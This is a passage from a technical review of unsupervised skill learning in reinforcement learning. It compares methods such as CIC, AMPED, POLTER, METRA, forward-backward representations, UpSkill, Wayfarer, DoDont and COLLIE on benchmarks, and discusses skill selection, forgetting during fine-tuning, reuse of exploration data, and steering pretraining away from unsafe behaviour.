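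CODE-SHARP's agent had help from a planning program that the fine-tuned agent lacked, but this help cannot explain most of the score. The same planning programs scored only 14.1 when each skill listed its full sequence of steps in advance instead of checking at every moment what was missing.

This study also comes close to testing directly for surplus skills. Bornemann and colleagues limited the planner to the skills the agent had acquired by a given point in the run. Scores rose consistently as they allowed it more skills, with Crafting and Dungeon improving early and Mines and Navigation later. As a group, the later skills were therefore not surplus for these four tasks, but many individual skills could still have been. The two planning programs printed in the paper call nine and eleven skills, 17 different ones in total. Those skills rely on others, and the other two tasks add more, but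 it is doubtful that all 90 were needed.

A large repertoire of skills also had surprising gaps. In the smaller game Craftax-Classic, which has 22 achievements, CODE-SHARP's agent made an iron pickaxe in 95% of episodes, which agents from two earlier methods never did. Yet it never achieved "Wake Up", which one of those agents managed 85% of the time, and it defeated a zombie in only 14% of episodes, compared with 97% for that same agent. Some of these failures may come from the test, which matched each achievement to the skill with the most similar name.

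How much of this counts as unsupervised is debatable. The agent receives no task reward, but the language model provides a good idea of what people find worth doing in such games, and the source code specifies what is possible. When Bornemann and colleagues withheld the source code, the language model used Minecraft's crafting recipes, which differ from Craftax's. The agent still did well on most achievements but never learned to make iron tools or mine diamonds.

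A final experiment also tested diamond mining. After pretraining on Craftax-Classic, the agents mined a diamond in 16% of episodes. Bornemann and colleagues then trained them for twice as long again, using only the archive's diamond skills and the skills leading up to them, and success rose to 63%. A method that trained for diamonds from the start had reached 45%, with more than three times as many steps in total. The researchers measured only diamonds after this second phase, so it is unknown how well the agents could still do everything else.

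## Choosing one skill and fine-tuning it: what is kept and what is lost

The Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark also measures only how well an agent does on its final task. A skill-learning agent spends the first 4,000 of its 100,000 adaptation steps choosing a skill and the other 96,000 fine-tuning its networks with that skill fixed. The agent may never have tried some of its skills, may have overwritten others while fine-tuning, and may have abandoned some behaviours before pretraining ended.

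### Four episodes to search 64 dimensions

An agent trained with contrastive intrinsic control (CIC) searches only a small part of its repertoire when it chooses a skill for a task. Each skill is a list of 64 numbers between 0 and 1, and the agent has four episodes of 1,000 steps to find a good one. In the search that Laskin and colleagues describe, the agent sets all 64 numbers to the same value, raises that value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and keeps the value that earned the most task reward. It therefore tries eleven skills, all on one diagonal of a 64-dimensional cube. A grid with the same spacing over the whole cube would have 11⁶⁴ points, or about 4 × 10⁶⁶.

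The candidates are also unlike the skills the agent usually practised in pretraining. It drew each skill's 64 numbers independently, so their average was nearly always close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.036. An average of 0.4 or 0.6 is almost three standard deviations away, and the agent almost never practised a skill that averaged 0.2 or 0.9. Even the candidate at 0.5 lacks an ordinary skill's mixture of high and low numbers. The robot's behaviour with these eleven candidates therefore depends on how well its network generalises.

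Laskin and colleagues compared this sweep with an all-zeros skill, a random skill, and two versions of the cross-entropy method, which draws some candidates, keeps the best and draws the next round near them. The sweep did best, though they present it as a stopgap for a very small budget. On Quadruped's Stand and Run tasks, the value chosen substantially affected the reward. They measured this before fine-tuning the networks, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference remains 96,000 steps later.

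The paper's pseudocode doesn't match this description. In the pseudocode, the agent switches to another skill every 100 steps during the search but takes random actions throughout. Its reward would then not depend on the skill, and keeping the skill with the highest reward would amount to choosing one at random.

The released code seems to avoid the problem by not searching for a skill. *Balancing State Exploration and Skill Diversity in Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the ComSD paper, reports that the official implementation sets every number in the skill to 0.5. The fine-tuning command in Laskin and colleagues' repository is consistent with this, since it specifies an agent, a task and a saved copy of the networks but no search. If the published scores came from this code, CIC reached its interquartile mean of 0.77 with a single skill fixed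 in advance.

The midpoint has some theoretical appeal. In Eysenbach and colleagues' idealised model, the average of an agent's skills is the best starting point for an unknown task, and *POLTER* (Schubert, Benjamins and colleagues, 2022) treats the centre of the skill space as an estimate of that average. But the behaviour produced by the average skill vector can differ from the average of the agent's behaviours. If a robot walks left at 0 and right at 1, averaging the two behaviours would put it on each side half the time, but at 0.5 it may stand still.

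### What a better choice would be worth

AMPED has only 16 skills, so Cho and colleagues could fine-tune each one separately on four tasks, with three random seeds. The table compares the returns with those from two other ways of using the skills and from the benchmark's reference agent.

| Task | Random skills, switched regularly | Learned selector | One skill, average of the 16 | One skill, best of the 16 | Reference agent |
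|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Flip | 686 | 674 | 719 | 913 | 799 |
| Walker Run | 517 | 467 | 503 | 603 | 796 |
| Quadruped Stand | 816 | 906 | 911 | 959 | 920 |
| Quadruped Walk | 816 | 890 | 837 | 912 | 866 |

When the agent starts from the best skill, it beats the reference on three of the four tasks. Picking a skill at random instead lowers its score by an average of 194 points on Walker Flip, but only 48 on Quadruped Stand. On some tasks, then, the repertoire may seem weak partly because the agent fails to find the right skill in it.

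These gaps are probably somewhat too large, because the best of sixteen noisy results will beat the average even if all the skills are equally good. Finding the best skill this way also takes sixteen full fine-tuning runs, which total 1.6 million steps, nearly as many as the reference agent's two million training steps.

The learned selector, a second network that picks a skill at every step, was meant to find good skills within the normal budget. It did worse than the average single skill on three of the four tasks. Cho and colleagues suspect that sparse rewards made its estimates unstable. Near the end of fine-tuning, the selector was using about three or four of the sixteen skills, depending on the task. Because it chose poorly, this is weak evidence that the other skills were useless.

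Whether a more varied repertoire makes the choice easier is disputed. Cho and colleagues prove a result for an agent that sees n examples of the ideal behaviour and picks the skill that most resembles them. It picks the right one with a probability of at least 1 − η if

n ≥ (2/Δ²)(S log 2 + log H − log η), where Δ = δ − 2ε.

Here S is the number of states, H is the length of an episode, δ is the smallest difference between any two skills, and ε is the difference between the ideal behaviour and the nearest skill. Both differences range from 0, for behaviours that spend the same share of their time in each state, to 1, for behaviours that have no states in common. With 10 states, 100 steps per episode and a 5% chance of error, a margin Δ of 0.5 requires about 116 examples, and a margin of 0.25 requires about 465. Fewer examples are therefore needed when the skills differ more from each other.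 But an agent in the benchmark receives only a reward, with no examples of the ideal behaviour.

Liu and colleagues expect the opposite in practice. They argue that 4,000 steps are too few to find a suitable skill in a large set, and that greater diversity makes the choice harder. The two views are compatible. When the number of skills is fixed, larger differences between them make it easier to recognise the one that fits. But if the skills cover more kinds of behaviour, a smaller share of them will suit any one task, so a short search is more likely to miss every suitable skill.

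Liu and colleagues also observe that the score in the first few steps has little to do with the final score on tasks of this kind. A crouch earns nothing on a jumping task but may be a good position for learning to jump. An agent that chooses a skill by its immediate reward could reject the crouch, no matter how many skills it had time to try.

### Forgetting a skill before the task calls for it

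During the 96,000 steps of fine-tuning, the agent runs only the chosen skill, and nothing in this training preserves what the shared network does for other values of z.

Experiments with other pretrained agents suggest that the damage can be fast. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) divides a task into states the agent meets early and states it reaches only after mastering the early ones. In a single episode of one test, a simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object to a new place, pull a peg out of a wall and then push an object around a wall. The pretrained arm could already do the last two jobs, but it got no practice at them while it was learning to hammer, and every change to the shared weights could make it worse at them.

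The arm's success at pushing the object around the wall had fallen to zero after 100,000 steps, the length of the benchmark's whole adaptation phase. The network still gave a high probability to some of the right actions then, but no longer did after 500,000 steps. The arm eventually relearned the skill in a different way. Over the full sequence, ordinary fine-tuning performed almost the same as starting with random weights, so the arm had gained almost nothing from two skills that the task did require.

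The remedy that worked best on the arm was to keep rehearsing. Before fine-tuning, Wołczyk and colleagues collected states from pretraining and recorded what the pretrained policy π* would do in each. They then added a penalty to the training objective,

average over the stored states of KL(π*(s) ‖ π(s)),

which grows as the new policy π departs from the old one in those states. With this penalty, known as behavioural cloning, the arm completed all four jobs in 80% of its attempts. A variant called kickstarting applies the same penalty to the states the agent is currently visiting. Elastic weight consolidation needs no stored states and instead penalises changes to the weights that mattered most to the old policy. It also beat ordinary fine-tuning on the arm, but by less.

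In NetHack, a dungeon game with many levels, the agent pretrained to imitate a rule-based program scored about 5,000 points. Fine-tuning alone lowered its score, which did not recover. With kickstarting, the score passed 10,000. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Wołczyk and colleagues pretrained an agent on the seventh room and everything beyond it, then had it play from the beginning. Its success rate in the seventh room dropped while it learned the earlier rooms. The rate began to rise again when the agent got back to the seventh room, after about 20 million steps, but never returned to its original level.

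The right remedy depends on where the pretrained policy is competent. Kickstarting failed on the arm and in *Montezuma's Revenge* because it also made the agent copy the old policy in the early states, where that policy didn't know what to do. NetHack has a side branch of box-pushing puzzles that brings no immediate reward but leads to valuable equipment. With fine-tuning alone, the agent lost its ability to solve these puzzles as it learned to pursue quicker points. Even kickstarting struggled to preserve the ability, because the agent didn't reach the puzzles early in training, whereas behavioural cloning kept training the agent on them. An ability can therefore seem surplus for much of training and still matter to the final score.

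None of these agents had learned its skills without supervision, so we cannot apply the figures to CIC or DIAYN. Most of the benchmark's tasks also lack late stages of this kind. A Walker that forgets how to flip does no worse on Run, and when Flip is the task, the benchmark starts again from the saved weights. Overwriting would matter more for a robot that had to learn one task after another with the same networks.

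Wołczyk and colleagues warn that rehearsal can also do harm, because it stops an agent from improving if the pretrained policy is poor. Most of CIC's skills are chaotic, and an agent that had to stay close to one of them would probably take longer to learn to walk. A penalty for moving away from a skill makes sense if the skill already does part of the task, and the agent would have to establish that first.

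### Behaviours that came and went during pretraining

A knowledge-based or data-based agent trains a single policy on a changing reward, so it can lose behaviours even before it receives a task.

Schubert and colleagues try to preserve something of the earlier stages. Their method, POLTER, saves copies of the policy at intervals during pretraining and adds a term to the policy's training objective:

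L = L₀ + α KL(π̃ ‖ π),

where L₀ is the original objective and α sets the strength of the pull. The ensemble policy π̃ picks one saved copy at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. The agent thus keeps exploring, but it stays closer to the average of what it used to do.

Schubert and colleagues justify the method with the same theory that supports CIC's midpoint. They treat each saved copy as an implicit skill, because the agent learned each one under a different intrinsic reward. According to the theory, the average of these skills is the best starting point. The proof assumes that each copy was optimal for the reward at the time. A real agent is unlikely to achieve that while its reward keeps changing, so the evidence for the method has to come from its results.

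On the benchmark's twelve tasks, POLTER raised the interquartile mean of the knowledge-based and data-based methods by 19% on average. ProtoRL gained the most, going from about 0.55 to 0.77, or 40%. But that baseline is low, since ProtoRL scored 0.65 without POLTER in the 2022 re-run, which would make the gain about 18%. The benefit grew with longer pretraining, as one would expect if the agent had more past behaviour to lose.

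The saved behaviours did not themselves solve the tasks. Agents with and without POLTER performed about equally well at the start of fine-tuning and began to improve at the same point, but those with POLTER then improved faster. The speed-up was about 40% on Walker and Quadruped and 10% on Jaco. The method preserves a better position from which to learn, but the agent still has only one policy and cannot call up an earlier behaviour on request.

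An average policy is also a poor starting point for unusual tasks. In Schubert and colleagues' pendulum experiments, POLTER helped an RND agent learn to swing the pendulum up and balance it. It slightly hurt the agent when the task was to spin the pendulum as fast as possible, which is far from anything an average policy does.

For the competence-based methods, POLTER made no noticeable difference overall. These methods already average over their skills in some way, and POLTER ignores the skill vector when it saves a copy. Copies running different skills produce different actions, which partly cancel out. With CIC, the best POLTER strength was zero on the two bodies with legs and 4 on the Jaco arm. CIC with POLTER reached an interquartile mean of 0.84, higher than AMPED's average return of about 0.80 of the reference. But these are different statistics, and Schubert and colleagues chose the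 strength using scores on the same tasks.

### Leaving the pretrained policy alone

Bagot keeps the weights of a pretrained policy fixed, so adapting to a task cannot overwrite it. The policy is a behavioural foundation model, which takes a task vector z as input. The agent starts without a dataset of rewarded states, so it has to act, observe the rewards and work out which z fits the task.

Like APS, Bagot's method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Each reward the agent observes therefore gives it one equation for the weights, which helps it evaluate every possible z, whereas CIC's sweep uses each reward to evaluate only one candidate. With 64 features and an exact fit, rewards from 64 suitably varied states would be enough to determine the task vector.

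The drawback is that the agent can never do better than its best pretrained skill, because it cannot improve that skill by training on the task.

A less drastic option is to change the learning algorithm. *An Empirical Investigation of Mutual Information Skill Learning* compares off-policy algorithms, which learn from stored experience, with on-policy ones, which learn only from what the current policy has just done. Agents with on-policy algorithms covered more states, but those with off-policy algorithms adapted to later tasks in fewer steps. The faster adaptation may have little to do with the skills, because off-policy algorithms generally need less experience to learn any task. The study also found that regularising the discriminator improved results, and that the discriminator's architecture and the choice of bound on the mutual information significantly affected performance on later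 tasks.

### When a lost skill was no loss

CIC's untried skills are no evidence of surplus, because the search covers eleven points at most, and perhaps only one.

AMPED's test of all sixteen skills is more informative. On Quadruped Stand, the average skill finishes within 48 points of the best, so fine-tuning makes nearly any of them good enough. The agent could lose most of them and still do almost as well, so they are surplus for that task whether or not it ever tries them. On Walker Flip, the best skill finishes far ahead of the average one, and an agent that overlooks it loses a useful skill because of a flaw in the procedure.

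Forgetting a skill is a fault of the procedure when the task needs that skill later, as it did with the robot arm. The 80% success rate with rehearsal shows that the arm's old skills were worth keeping. If a task never needs a skill, overwriting it does not hurt performance on that task. POLTER's results are an intermediate case, because the earlier behaviours earned no more reward at the start, but staying close to their average made the agent train faster.

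## Combining skills, and reusing what pretraining leaves behind

A robot that has to visit four places in turn can't do it with one skill that always walks north. It could fine-tune that skill until it learned to turn, which risks overwriting its other skills, or it could leave all its skills unchanged and switch between them. Switching can make use of skills that seem unnecessary when the agent may keep only one.

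### A controller for frozen skills

Hierarchical control adds a second policy, the controller, on top of the pretrained one. It works as follows:

1. Freeze the weights of the skill policy.
2. Give the controller the current state and some information about the task, such as the position of a goal, and let it choose a skill vector z.
3. Run the skill policy with that z for a fixed number of steps, then let the controller choose again.
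4. Train the controller on the task reward.

The controller has far fewer decisions to learn than an agent that issues every motor command. In the experiments in *METRA*, it chooses a skill only eight times per episode, every 25 steps in the 200-step episodes of the Ant and the half-cheetah and every 50 steps in the 400-step episodes of the Quadruped and the Humanoid.

The Ant had to reach a series of goals, and the other three robots each had to reach a single goal. In a fifth task, the half-cheetah had to jump over hurdles. Over four seeds, the controller got the best or nearly the best return on all five tasks when it used METRA's skills. The competing skills came from DIAYN, CIC, LSD and, for the state-based robots, DADS.

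Four of the five tasks reward the robot for reaching a location, which suits skills trained to travel. Some goals were also easy to reach. The Humanoid's goal was a random point in a square ten units wide, and the robot only had to come within three units of it. If the robot starts at the centre of the square, about 28% of the possible goals are already within that distance.

*Can a MISL Fly?* repeats two of these tests, the Humanoid's goal and the hurdles, with ten seeds. Contrastive successor features (CSF) and METRA did about equally well, and both did better than the older skill learners.

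A controller can only combine what the frozen skills already do. If none of them makes the half-cheetah jump, it will not clear a hurdle no matter how long the controller trains. The skills also have to work from any state where the controller selects them, and METRA's skills often fail from unfamiliar starting points.

### Reaching a goal with no further training

METRA doesn't need a controller to reach a goal, because the agent can choose the skill that points from the encoding of its current state to the encoding of the goal.

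*METRA* compares this rule with three other ways of reaching a goal. LSD uses the same rule with its own encoder. DIAYN runs the skill that its discriminator considers most likely to have produced the goal state. LEXA uses a separate policy trained to reach goals. The researchers measured how far from the goal each robot ended up or, in the kitchen, how many of six tasks the arm completed. METRA did best in all five environments over eight seeds. LEXA had some success in three of them but struggled with the Ant and the Humanoid, probably because these robots' movements are hard to model completely.

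The rule has limits. A goal for the Ant is a full state of 29 numbers, including its joint angles, but the two-number encoder represents little except position. The robot can therefore reach the right place but can't take up the right pose. In the kitchen, the arm did better when it kept its first z for the whole episode than when it recalculated z at every step, so the direction from the current state was evidently not always a good guide.

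CSF's results depend on the robot too. *Can a MISL Fly?* measures the share of an episode that the robot spends at its goal. All the methods performed about equally well with the half-cheetah. With the Humanoid, METRA performed slightly better than CSF, and both performed better than the rest.

### From a reward function to a skill

A task such as running fast has no single goal state. Forward-backward (FB) representations, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021, let an agent compute a skill directly from a reward function.

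An FB agent learns to predict how often it will visit each state in future if it takes a given action now and then follows a given policy. Later visits count for less, as in the discounted return. If M(s,a,s′) is the predicted number of visits to state s′, the expected return is

Q(s,a) = Σ M(s,a,s′) r(s′).

M doesn't depend on the reward, so the agent can learn it during pretraining and use it for any later task. But a robot has far too many states for a table of M. FB therefore approximates each entry by multiplying two short lists of numbers:

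M(s,a,s′) ≈ F(s,a,z) · B(s′).

The forward network F summarises where the agent is heading under the policy for z, and the backward network B summarises a state it might reach. When a task has a reward function, the agent calculates z = Σ r(s)B(s), in practice as an average over stored states. In each state, it then takes the action with the highest F(s,a,z) · z.

Suppose a robot moves between a kitchen, with B = (1, 0), and an office, with B = (0, 1). A reward of 1 in the kitchen and 0 in the office gives z = (1, 0). If turning left has F = (70, 30), it leads to 70 expected discounted visits to the kitchen and 30 to the office. If turning right has F = (60, 40), left scores 70 and right scores 60, so the robot turns left.

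In this method, z is both a task description and a skill. Pretraining doesn't reward the agent for making its skills distinct, because each skill is meant to be the best response to some reward. The repertoire is much larger than any list of tasks. An agent with four tasks uses four values of z from a continuous space, although many of the other values may produce almost the same behaviour.

An exact factorisation would give the agent an optimal policy for every reward function. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points to the length of the lists and the training data's coverage of the environment as practical limits. Some tasks, such as spending equal time in every part of a room, also can't be expressed as a reward for each state. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella,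 Rupf and colleagues, 2026) extends FB to such tasks by learning policies that act partly at random, then searching for the best z when the task arrives.

### When the agent computes the wrong skill

An FB agent can still pick a poor z. Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, demonstrate this with a point that moves around a ring. Most of the stored states are near the ring's inner edge, so those states dominate the average that determines z. When the reward forms a cross over the whole ring, FB's z corresponds to a blurred version of that cross.

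Their method, ZOL, starts from this z and improves it without changing the networks. It first estimates how much more often the policy for z would visit each stored state and action than the dataset did:

w(s,a) = (1 − γ) W(z) · B(s,a),

where W(z) is the average of F over starting states. Weighting the stored rewards by w gives an estimate of how well the policy would do on the task. ZOL then adjusts z step by step to raise the estimate, with penalties for extreme weights and for moving far from the original z.

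Asadulaev and colleagues tested ZOL on 16 control tasks, four for each of four bodies. The table shows the average of the published returns for each body.

| Method | Practises on the task? | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped | Point in a maze | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB | No | 809 | 459 | 441 | 662 | 592.5 |
| ZOL | No | 822 | 513 | 480 | 695 | 627.2 |
| HILP | No | 738 | 486 | 430 | 500 | 538.5 |
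| TD-JEPA | No | 768 | 536 | 553 | 357 | 553.2 |
| LoLA | Yes | 793 | 513 | 481 | 681 | 616.9 |
| ReLA | Yes | 671 | 448 | 567 | 658 | 585.8 |

ZOL beats FB on every task, by anywhere from 2 points on Walker Run to 96 on Cheetah Walk, and its overall average is about 6% higher. Both use the same networks, so FB's original rule left some of the agent's ability unused. But of the six methods, ZOL scores highest on only five tasks and ties for first on a sixth. ReLA beats it on all four Quadruped tasks, although Asadulaev and colleagues single out the Quadruped as a strength. The published margins of error come from repeated test runs, so they don't measure how much the scores would change if the agents were pretrained again from scratch.

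A better z cannot produce behaviour that the agent never learned. On a separate set of eight mazes and manipulation problems, ZOL raised the average success rate only from 45% to 47%. On the problem with two cubes, FB, ZOL, LoLA and ReLA each succeeded in at most 3% of attempts.

All the agents in the table learned from data gathered by random network distillation (RND), so the skills they were learning did not affect which data was collected. In *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration*, Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025) let the FB agent collect its own data. They train several forward networks with one shared backward network, and use the spread in the forward networks' predictions to measure how uncertain a skill's return is. The agent samples a set of skills, follows the one with the most uncertain return for 100 steps, then chooses again.

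In tests on 15 tasks across five bodies, with ten seeds, the agent needed less experience than an FB agent that practised randomly chosen skills, and it ended up as good or better. The difference was small on Cheetah, where random skills already explored well. An agent that chose random actions instead of random skills did poorly on every body, so even randomly chosen skills are useful for gathering data.

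### Keeping the data and discarding the policy

The data can be useful even without the agent that collected them. In 2022, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, built a benchmark called ExORL on this idea. It has three steps:

1. An agent explores without a task reward and stores every state, action and next state.
2. When a task arrives, its reward function labels each stored transition with a reward.
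3. A new agent learns the task from the labelled data, without acting in the environment.

They collected data with the eight methods from the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark and with random actions, usually for a million steps. After a million steps on Walker, the data from ICM (knowledge-based), ProtoRL (data-based) and APS (competence-based) gave similar results, all much better than those from random data.

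The ranking depended on the amount of data, which Yarats and colleagues varied from 100,000 to 10 million steps when training new agents on Walk and Run. Data from DIAYN, a skill learner, worked best when there was little of it, while data from ICM, a knowledge-based method, worked best when there was a lot. Both findings come from two tasks on one body. On the Jaco arm, where exploring agents again strayed too far from the target, random actions produced better data than any of the eight methods.

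The advantage over task-specific data was clearer. Yarats and colleagues trained one agent to stand, then compared the experience it collected with ProtoRL's data on Stand, Walk, Run and Flip. New agents scored 106% higher on average with ProtoRL's data than with the standing agent's. The standing agent probably recorded little running or flipping, so its data were good only for standing.

In another test, however, a dataset of a million transitions mixed exploratory data with data from an agent trained on a different task. With only 25% exploratory data, the new agent did nearly as well on the unfamiliar task as with 100%, so much of the exploratory data was redundant for the two pairs of tasks tested.

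Reusing data fails if the data lacks the behaviour the task requires. On Cheetah Run, the new agents remained well below the best possible score, probably because exploration had rarely reached fast running. The learning algorithm also has to suit the data. TD3, which was designed for agents that act in their environment, usually beat three algorithms designed for fixed datasets. Some of those three keep the new policy close to the recorded behaviour, which hurts when that behaviour is a mixture of unrelated movements.

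With data reuse, all of the old agent's skills are surplus, since the new agent never runs them. But if the old agent had never practised a skill, the dataset would lack the transitions that skill produced, which could affect what the new agent learns.

### Why variety pays when several attempts are allowed

So far the agent has had to commit to one course of behaviour. Sometimes it can make several attempts and needs only one to succeed, as when a program has to pass a set of tests. Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, apply mutual-information skill learning to language models in this setting. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p,

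pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Language models often repeat themselves, so their attempts are not independent. Shah and colleagues give a rough correction, in which k attempts with correlation ρ count as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five attempts count as about 1.7 independent ones.

Suppose a model has two approaches to a problem, one that works 90% of the time and one that works 10% of the time. If it picks an approach at random for each of two attempts, it succeeds 75% of the time. If it tries each approach once, it succeeds 91% of the time. If it uses the good approach twice, it succeeds 99% of the time, so variety helps only when the model can't tell which approach suits the problem.

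UpSkill puts a short prefix with a number z, usually from 1 to 5, before each problem. During training, the model is rewarded for correct answers and also for answers that depend on z. For each token, the small unit of text that the model writes at a time, the second reward is

log [ p(token | z) / average of p(token | z′) over all five codes ].

The reward is 0 for a token that is equally likely under every code and log 5, or about 1.61, for a token that is possible under only one. When the model later has five attempts, it uses each code once.

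Shah and colleagues first trained a small model on an arithmetic puzzle. With the correctness reward alone, its five attempts became identical, and both pass@1 and pass@5 were 0.793. With UpSkill, the model came to favour different arithmetic operations under different codes. Pass@5 rose to 0.897, but pass@1 fell to 0.390, so a user who wanted a single answer would be much worse off. Five independent attempts, each with a 0.390 chance of success, would reach a pass@5 of about 0.92, so the model's attempts had become almost independent.

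The trade-off did not appear on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. UpSkill raised pass@5 for Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, by 3.4% on average without lowering pass@1. Llama 3.1-8B gained about 3%. Shah and colleagues suggest that a model can vary its reasoning on a word problem and still reach the same answer, whereas changing any part of the puzzle's short expressions usually changes the result. They excluded training runs that failed to improve correctness or to make answers depend on the code, so a new user will probably see a somewhat smaller benefit.

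They also trained models on the mutual-information reward alone, without telling them which answers were correct. Pass@5 rose by 5.2% for Qwen and 0.8% for Llama compared with the untrained models. Llama's gain is small enough to be noise on 500 test problems, but Qwen's suggests that it already had useful alternative approaches that it seldom tried.

The method failed in other cases. A smaller model, distilled from DeepSeek's R1, lost 9.8% on pass@5 with both rewards but gained 5.2% with the correctness reward alone. On HumanEval, a programming test, the models trained on word problems with UpSkill did no better than those trained without it, and the Llama model did substantially worse than before training. Using more than five codes on GSM8K did not significantly improve results and sometimes made them worse.

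Any claim about surplus should therefore include the number of attempts, along with the list of tasks and the amount of training. If the model has one attempt, an approach that solves 10% of problems is surplus when another approach solves 90%. With two attempts, the weaker approach is worth keeping if it solves some problems that the better one always gets wrong.

### Learning skills during the task

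An agent may not need a separate practice phase to learn a repertoire of skills. Wayfarer, the agent from *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (October 2026), learns its skills while it plays for points. Its skills are options, which are policies with a rule for when to stop.

Wayfarer trains three networks at once. The first learns features of the screen that change slowly as the agent plays, such as which part of the game world it is in. This network also learns to infer the agent's actions from the screens before and after them, which steers the features towards things the agent can influence. The second network learns two options for each feature, one rewarded for increasing it and the other for decreasing it. This is similar to METRA's reward for moving through an encoding in a chosen direction. The third network learns from the game's points when to press a single button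 and when to hand control to an option.

The agent played ten Atari games chosen for their difficulty, with five runs of 200 million frames per game. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, its median score was 0.69, its interquartile mean 0.65 and its mean 0.54. It did better than Rainbow and IQN, two established agents that also learn without a model of the game, and about as well as DreamerV3, which has a world model and plays several copies of the game in parallel.

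Wayfarer did much worse without options. In shorter runs of 100 million frames, its median score was 2.51 times as high with options as without them. Its mean score was only 1.21 times as high, so the benefit was probably uneven across games. When the agent used options only to explore and never learned how valuable they were, it remained competitive in the games that are hardest to explore but did worse overall.

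In one run of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent relied heavily on options soon after entering a new room and returned to single button presses as the room became familiar. The main network learned finer control from the experience the options produced. The finished agent might score just as well in familiar rooms without some of its options, which would make them surplus there even though they had helped it learn. Two other options, which the agent had learned in the first room, also let it climb ladders and ropes and avoid deadly skulls in rooms it had never seen.

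Skills learned during a task can still earn no reward. In *Pitfall!*, the agent used Wayfarer's options to cross a deadly puddle, jump over holes and explore underground, but it never got a positive score.

Wayfarer is evidence that an agent can learn a useful repertoire of skills without a separate pretraining phase. Its options still train on an intrinsic reward, so the result isn't evidence against intrinsic rewards. The study didn't test an agent that had learned the same options in advance, so it doesn't show whether learning them in advance would be better or worse for a given amount of experience.

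The answer probably depends on how many tasks share an environment. Each Atari game has only one task, and Wayfarer starts from scratch in every game. For a Quadruped that will later have to stand, walk, jump and run, one pretraining phase can serve all four tasks. If the Quadruped learned its skills during each task instead, it would have to learn the useful ones four times, unless it kept them between tasks.

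## Unwanted behaviour, and steering pretraining toward wanted skills

A robot has to practise a skill to learn it, so a surplus skill can do harm even if no later task calls for it. After their warning about human intent in the 2021 benchmark, Laskin and colleagues proposed keeping exploration within broad human preferences, for example by having agents explore without harming their environment. A year later they gave a more concrete warning about CIC, which rewards varied movement, including thrashing about. They write that the chaotic movements CIC learned on Walker and Quadruped "would most likely break the robot" in the real world.

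Neither paper measured damage, because the robots were simulated. Later researchers took up the proposal by limiting the skills agents learn during pretraining. A person provides some information about which behaviours they want, and the agent's reward is changed accordingly.

### Videos of what to do and what to avoid

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Do's and Don'ts*, start from METRA, which rewards skills for travelling far. Their method, DoDont, normally uses eight videos, four of desirable behaviour and four of undesirable behaviour. A classifier learns to tell the two kinds apart from pairs of successive states. Its output p(s,s′), the probability that a step belongs with the desirable videos, multiplies METRA's reward:

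r = p(s,s′) (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z.

A step that would earn a reward of 1 under METRA earns 0.9 if the classifier gives it a 90% chance of being desirable, and 0.1 if the chance is 10%.

In one test, the desirable videos showed a Quadruped running and the undesirable ones showed random movement. METRA's Quadruped mostly rolled across the floor, while DoDont's ran upright. DoDont's also covered more ground and ran in all directions, although the videos showed only a few. When the undesirable videos showed rolling and flipping, the agents learned to run and largely avoided both.

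Kim and colleagues also tried writing the preferences by hand. This worked very well when the left side of the floor was hazardous, because the rule simply assigned 1 to the right side and 0 to the left. It worked badly when the half-cheetah had to run without flipping, because ordinary running sometimes triggered the penalty for flipping, which discouraged it from running at all. Videos therefore seem most useful for behaviour that is easy to recognise but hard to define.

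However, the desirable videos come from the same simulated environment and show agents that can already run. A designer who has such videos has probably already solved one of the later tasks. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such videos are not readily available for real applications, and suggest training the classifier on general video instead.

### Labels on the agent's own practice

COLLIE needs no examples in advance. Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLIE*, have a labeller mark 20-step segments of the agent's own practice as good, neutral or bad, usually 40 segments in all. To extend these labels to every other state, they use the agent's encoding φ, which places states a few steps apart close together. Let d₀, d₁ and d₂ be the distances from a state to the nearest bad, neutral and good labelled states. The weight on METRA's reward is then

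w(s) = (e^(−d₁) + 2e^(−d₂)) / (e^(−d₀) + e^(−d₁) + e^(−d₂)),

which lies between 0 and 2. For a state that matches a good example and is 2 away from the nearest neutral one and 4 away from the nearest bad one, the weight is 1.85. If good and bad change places, it is 0.15.

The table shows "safe coverage", averaged over five seeds. This score adds a point for each safe square of floor the agent visits and subtracts one for each unsafe square. The DoDont agents here learned from labels collected during training instead of from prepared videos.

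| Test | METRA | DoDont, with labels | COLLIE | Hand-written weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, keep to the north | −1,426 | 1,307 | 1,333 | 1,381 |
| Ant, stay within a range | −1,247 | −428 | 362 | 621 |
| Ant, avoid a hazardous hole | 1,179 | 1,132 | 1,149 | 1,296 |
| Quadruped (images), keep to the north | −201 | 115 | 128 | 113 |
| Humanoid (images), avoid a hazardous hole | 22 | 76 | 81 | 75 |

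COLLIE clearly beats DoDont only in the second test. The other gaps between them are smaller than the variation between seeds. In the third test, guidance made no measurable difference, partly because the score subtracts the number of unsafe squares visited from the number of safe ones. An Ant that visits 1,300 safe squares and 100 unsafe ones scores 1,200, more than an Ant that visits 1,100 safe squares and never enters the hole, even though a real robot might be unable to continue after entering the hole once.

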